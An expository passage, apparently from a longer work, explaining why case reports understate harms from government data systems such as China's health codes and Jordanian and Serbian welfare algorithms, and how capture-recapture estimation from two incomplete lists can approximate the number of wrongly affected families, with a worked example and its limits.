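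The cases that surface are also unusual in how many people they affected or how absurd the errors were. The red codes reached 1,317 people within days, two-thirds of them outside the province. If Feng Xianbin's department had targeted only the 20 most active organisers, each might have blamed a database error, and reporters would have had less reason to believe them. Officials who study the scandal could learn to target fewer people. The published errors in the Jordanian and Serbian systems are mostly absurd ones, such as the 21 tons of cardboard. A family can also lose its assistance because its recorded income is wrong by 10%, but the family may not notice the error, and it is less newsworthy.

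Case reports also can't show how often these wrongs happen. The cases of the 45 applicants in Jordan and the A 11 Initiative's clients prove that they do happen, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. Re-deciding a random sample of benefits decisions by hand would give a rate for benefits, but a government has to allow it.

When no government will count the victims, researchers can sometimes estimate the total from two incomplete lists. Statisticians used this method to estimate the death toll of Peru's internal conflict. Suppose an ombudsman knows of 40 families in a district who wrongly lost their benefits, a rights group knows of 30, and 6 families are on both lists. The ombudsman has found 6 of the group's 30 families, or 20%. If the ombudsman's 40 families are also 20% of all the families affected, the total is about 200, although the two lists together contain only 64.

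The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a family more likely to be on the other. But a family confident enough to approach the ombudsman is probably also more likely to approach the rights group, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Like household surveys, the method is of little use for police watchlists.
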